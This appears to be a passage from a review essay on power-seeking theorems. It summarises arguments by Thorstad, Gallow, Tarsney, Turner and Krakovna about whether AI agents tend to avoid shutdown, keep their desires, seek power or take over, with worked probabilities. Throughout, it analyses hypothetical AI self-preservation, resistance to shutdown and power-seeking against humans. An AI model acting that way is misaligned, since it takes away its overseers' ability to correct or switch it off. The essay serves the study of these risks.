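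Suppose instead that each final state the machine can reach by staying on has an independent 1% chance of being valued above shutdown after training. The machine then switches off 98% of the time with two such states, 37% with a hundred and 0.004% with a thousand. In this case the number of states determines whether the machine is likely to switch off, even though training gets each comparison right 99% of the time.

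Thorstad's example fits the first model, since someone who valued murder would probably have many other values wrong too. The CoinRun agents' errors also shared a cause, a habit of running to the right. That is some evidence that errors aren't independent, but nobody has measured how such errors are related when shutdown is an option.

### How strong are the biases of random desires?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad disputes and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. The agent is expected to like every possible world equally, and is as likely to like a world more than expected as less. How much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Because the agent may also care about the actions themselves, worlds reached by different actions count as different worlds.

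For any two courses of action in a one-off decision, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the theorems. In the farsighted limit of the shutdown example, "off" beats "on, then a" and "on, then b" half the time each, but it beats both at once only a third of the time.

Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards keeping its desires, choosing actions that lead to more choices later, and leaving less to chance. For the first bias, he considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will certainly choose a. If its values for all the resulting worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, for the same reason that the machine in the shutdown example stays on.

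The bias towards later choices can be much stronger. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With 100 prizes, each equally likely to be the one it wants most, the agent waits on the first day with probability 0.99. Gallow shows that the bias exists both for "resolute" agents, which choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it, and for "sophisticated" ones, which predict what they will want to do at each later step. These results agree with the theorems about keeping options open.

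The bias against chance is weaker. In his example of three actions that differ in how much they leave to chance, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a one-off decision among k actions, the agent chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2^(k−1), which is 25% for three actions.

This weaker bias still matters for shutdown, because what happens after a machine switches off may be easier to predict than what happens if it stays on. Suppose that "off" leads to one certain world and each of the two "on" plans leads to one of m equally likely worlds, with no overlap. If the agent's values for the worlds are independent and normally distributed, the results are:

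| Worlds each "on" plan might lead to (m) | Chance of "on" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 0.568 |
| 100 | 0.522 |

As m grows, the chance of "on" approaches one half for any fixed number of "on" plans. When a plan could lead almost anywhere, good and bad results average out, so no "on" plan looks much better or worse than average. The machine then chooses "off" whenever the one certain result of "off" is better than average. The two-thirds figure therefore depends on an environment where a machine that stays on can reliably achieve its goal.

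Keeping choices open also differs from staying alive, because a bias towards choices that may lead to more choices can make an agent risk its life. Gallow describes an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and then face the same choice again. A resolute agent with random desires will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin by playing.

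One reader objected that control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gather resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what an agent with randomly drawn desires would prefer in that decision. They disagree about the environment, in particular what an agent must give up to get resources and how reliably it can turn them into results.

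### Power that helps with every goal

Christian Tarsney defends a form of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His random agent maximizes expected utility, and its goal comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals and almost never produces complete indifference. He measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about, and compares two branches of a decision in four ways:

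| The first branch gives more power if its lotteries | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| include all those of the second, and more | more than half the time |
| extend beyond those of the second in every direction | always |
| include a relabelled copy of those of the second, and more | at least half the time |
| extend beyond such a copy in every direction | more than half the time |

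The first two rows depend much less on the premise that goals are equally likely. If one branch offers everything the other does, it is at least as good under every goal, so no prior over goals can reverse the preference. Only the last two rows rely on relabelling outcomes, as the orbit theorems do, and therefore on treating outcomes alike.

Tarsney argues that survival usually falls under the first two rows, on the idealized assumption that a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. In the shutdown example, this assumption would hold in the farsighted limit if state h had a third exit leading to d. "On" would then be at least as good as "off" for every goal, but a machine whose goal favoured d would still switch off one step later. Convergence that doesn't depend on the prior therefore keeps shutdown available, whereas the worry is about machines that give up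 that option.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible branches by power can predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12.

| Goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
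|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither branch has a majority of goals in every orbit. Predicting the choice here therefore requires knowing which orbits are likely, even if all goals within an orbit are equally likely.

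Such comparisons matter less to an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other option would serve its goal better. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that convergence is more useful for prediction if AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and less useful if they live among many others who can resist them. It leaves open how likely a random agent is to try to gain power when success is doubtful and failure would have bad consequences.

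In a simple case, success brings the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and failure brings its worst, worth 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an expected value of p, so the agent makes the attempt only if p exceeds the value of what it would otherwise get.

- If the alternative is one particular outcome for certain, and the values of a large number of outcomes are independent and uniform, the attempt is worthwhile for a share of goals about equal to p. A one-in-ten chance of success tempts about a tenth of random agents.
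- If the alternative is an even lottery over all these outcomes, it is worth about 1/2 for nearly every goal. Nearly all agents then make the attempt if p is clearly above 1/2, and hardly any do if it is clearly below.

The number of goals that favour seizing power therefore depends heavily on what the agent can expect if it doesn't try. Designers can influence those expectations somewhat by making the alternative attractive for the goals they think likely.

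### A shutdown state with many rooms

Thorstad's objection from "threat durability" concerns how the environment is described. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland.

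Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much alike, but points out that accepting this reply means no longer counting every permutation equally. If an agent may treat a thousand kinds of sheep-counting as one outcome, it may also treat many of the states available outside Dreamland as one outcome.

With a thousand states in Dreamland and two final states outside, the farsighted agent enters Dreamland for 99.8% of goals if it values every state independently. If it values all of Dreamland as a single state, it enters for a third of goals. The theorem doesn't determine which figure applies. One can argue that goals learned from tasks in the world will distinguish between states of the world and ignore the details of an idle machine. That seems plausible, and it would restore the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown,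 but it requires an added premise about which goals training produces.

### From staying on to taking over

Even a reliable prediction that a machine will stay on doesn't imply that it will harm anyone. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization says that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
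- Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit says that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. He adds that we can't simply assume a superintelligent agent would have to sacrifice little to gain power, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on its desires.

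The 2021 theorems go beyond Goal Realization by establishing something about choice, at least for the optimal agents they describe, but those results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In the shutdown example, even if all rankings are equally likely, two-thirds of goals favour staying on, but the damaging state b is best for only a third. The two figures would be close together if most of what a real machine could do by staying on came at people's expense. That is an empirical question, and Turner and colleagues' claim that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

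The critics also doubt that removing people keeps options open. Gallow suggests that a future without humans may offer fewer choices, because other agents force more decisions, and that trying to eliminate humanity may leave much to chance, because success depends on how people respond. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor. Tarsney adds that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, gaining power must at least partly mean taking it from others. A machine that wants to keep running and operators who want it off are probably in that position, so the objection is weaker for resisting shutdown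 than for causing human extinction.

Two of Thorstad's other challenges concern the kind of agent being modelled. He complains that the models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so, and that they leave out moral understanding and motivation. The first complaint is only partly about optimality, so extending the theorems to satisficers and other imperfect agents doesn't answer it. The missing moral understanding matters less than it seems, because an agent can know that people object to something and give their objection no weight. The theorems apply to such an agent as well as to an ignorant one. In the later paper, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. Its answer is good evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence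 of what a system would do while pursuing a goal.

A fifth challenge, "designer neutrality", is about the distribution of goals. The theorems describe what would happen if nobody used any judgement in designing the agent. Thorstad says this shows at most that designers should use judgement.

### Who has to show what?

Defenders can answer that the theorems shift the burden of proof. In an early online exchange, Turner argued that anyone who thinks a design would be unsafe at the optimum but safe in realistic training must give a strong explanation. Tarsney argues that if most possible goals favour seeking power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency away, and that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has it would be more than enough to worry about.

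To quantify this burden, suppose all goals in an orbit start equally likely and favor "on" by an n-to-one majority. To bring the chance of "on" down to 1%, training has to raise the odds of "off" by a factor of 99n, which is 198 for two final states and 99,000 for a thousand. But the task may be easier than these factors suggest, because in the ranking model used earlier, q = 0.01 achieves it for any number of final states. So the argument works against someone who offers no evidence about training, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough.

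Krakovna and Kramar's theorem answers part of the complaint about designer neutrality, because it counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Turner objected in 2023 that assuming the agent's goal is drawn at random from that set, as the theorem does, is a poor way to predict how trained networks behave. He had predicted the mouse's behaviour in the maze experiments more accurately by assuming that networks learn to seek whatever usually accompanied reward. Krakovna replied that such motives would probably lead to power-seeking too. Turner then agreed that the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but still thought the assumptions improbable. He considered power-seeking reasonably likely on other grounds.

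By then he had also changed his mind about his own work. In 2023 he wrote that both papers mistakenly treat reward as what a trained agent optimizes, the 2021 paper strongly and the 2022 paper to a lesser degree. He still thought the 2022 results were informative about decision-makers that choose according to the outcomes they care about, and said that the 2022 paper, unlike the 2021 one, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. In an undated note added to the early exchange, he conceded that his critic had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. In September 2024 he added that he no longer felt so pessimistic about technical alignment and saw misuse as the source of most of the remaining risk.
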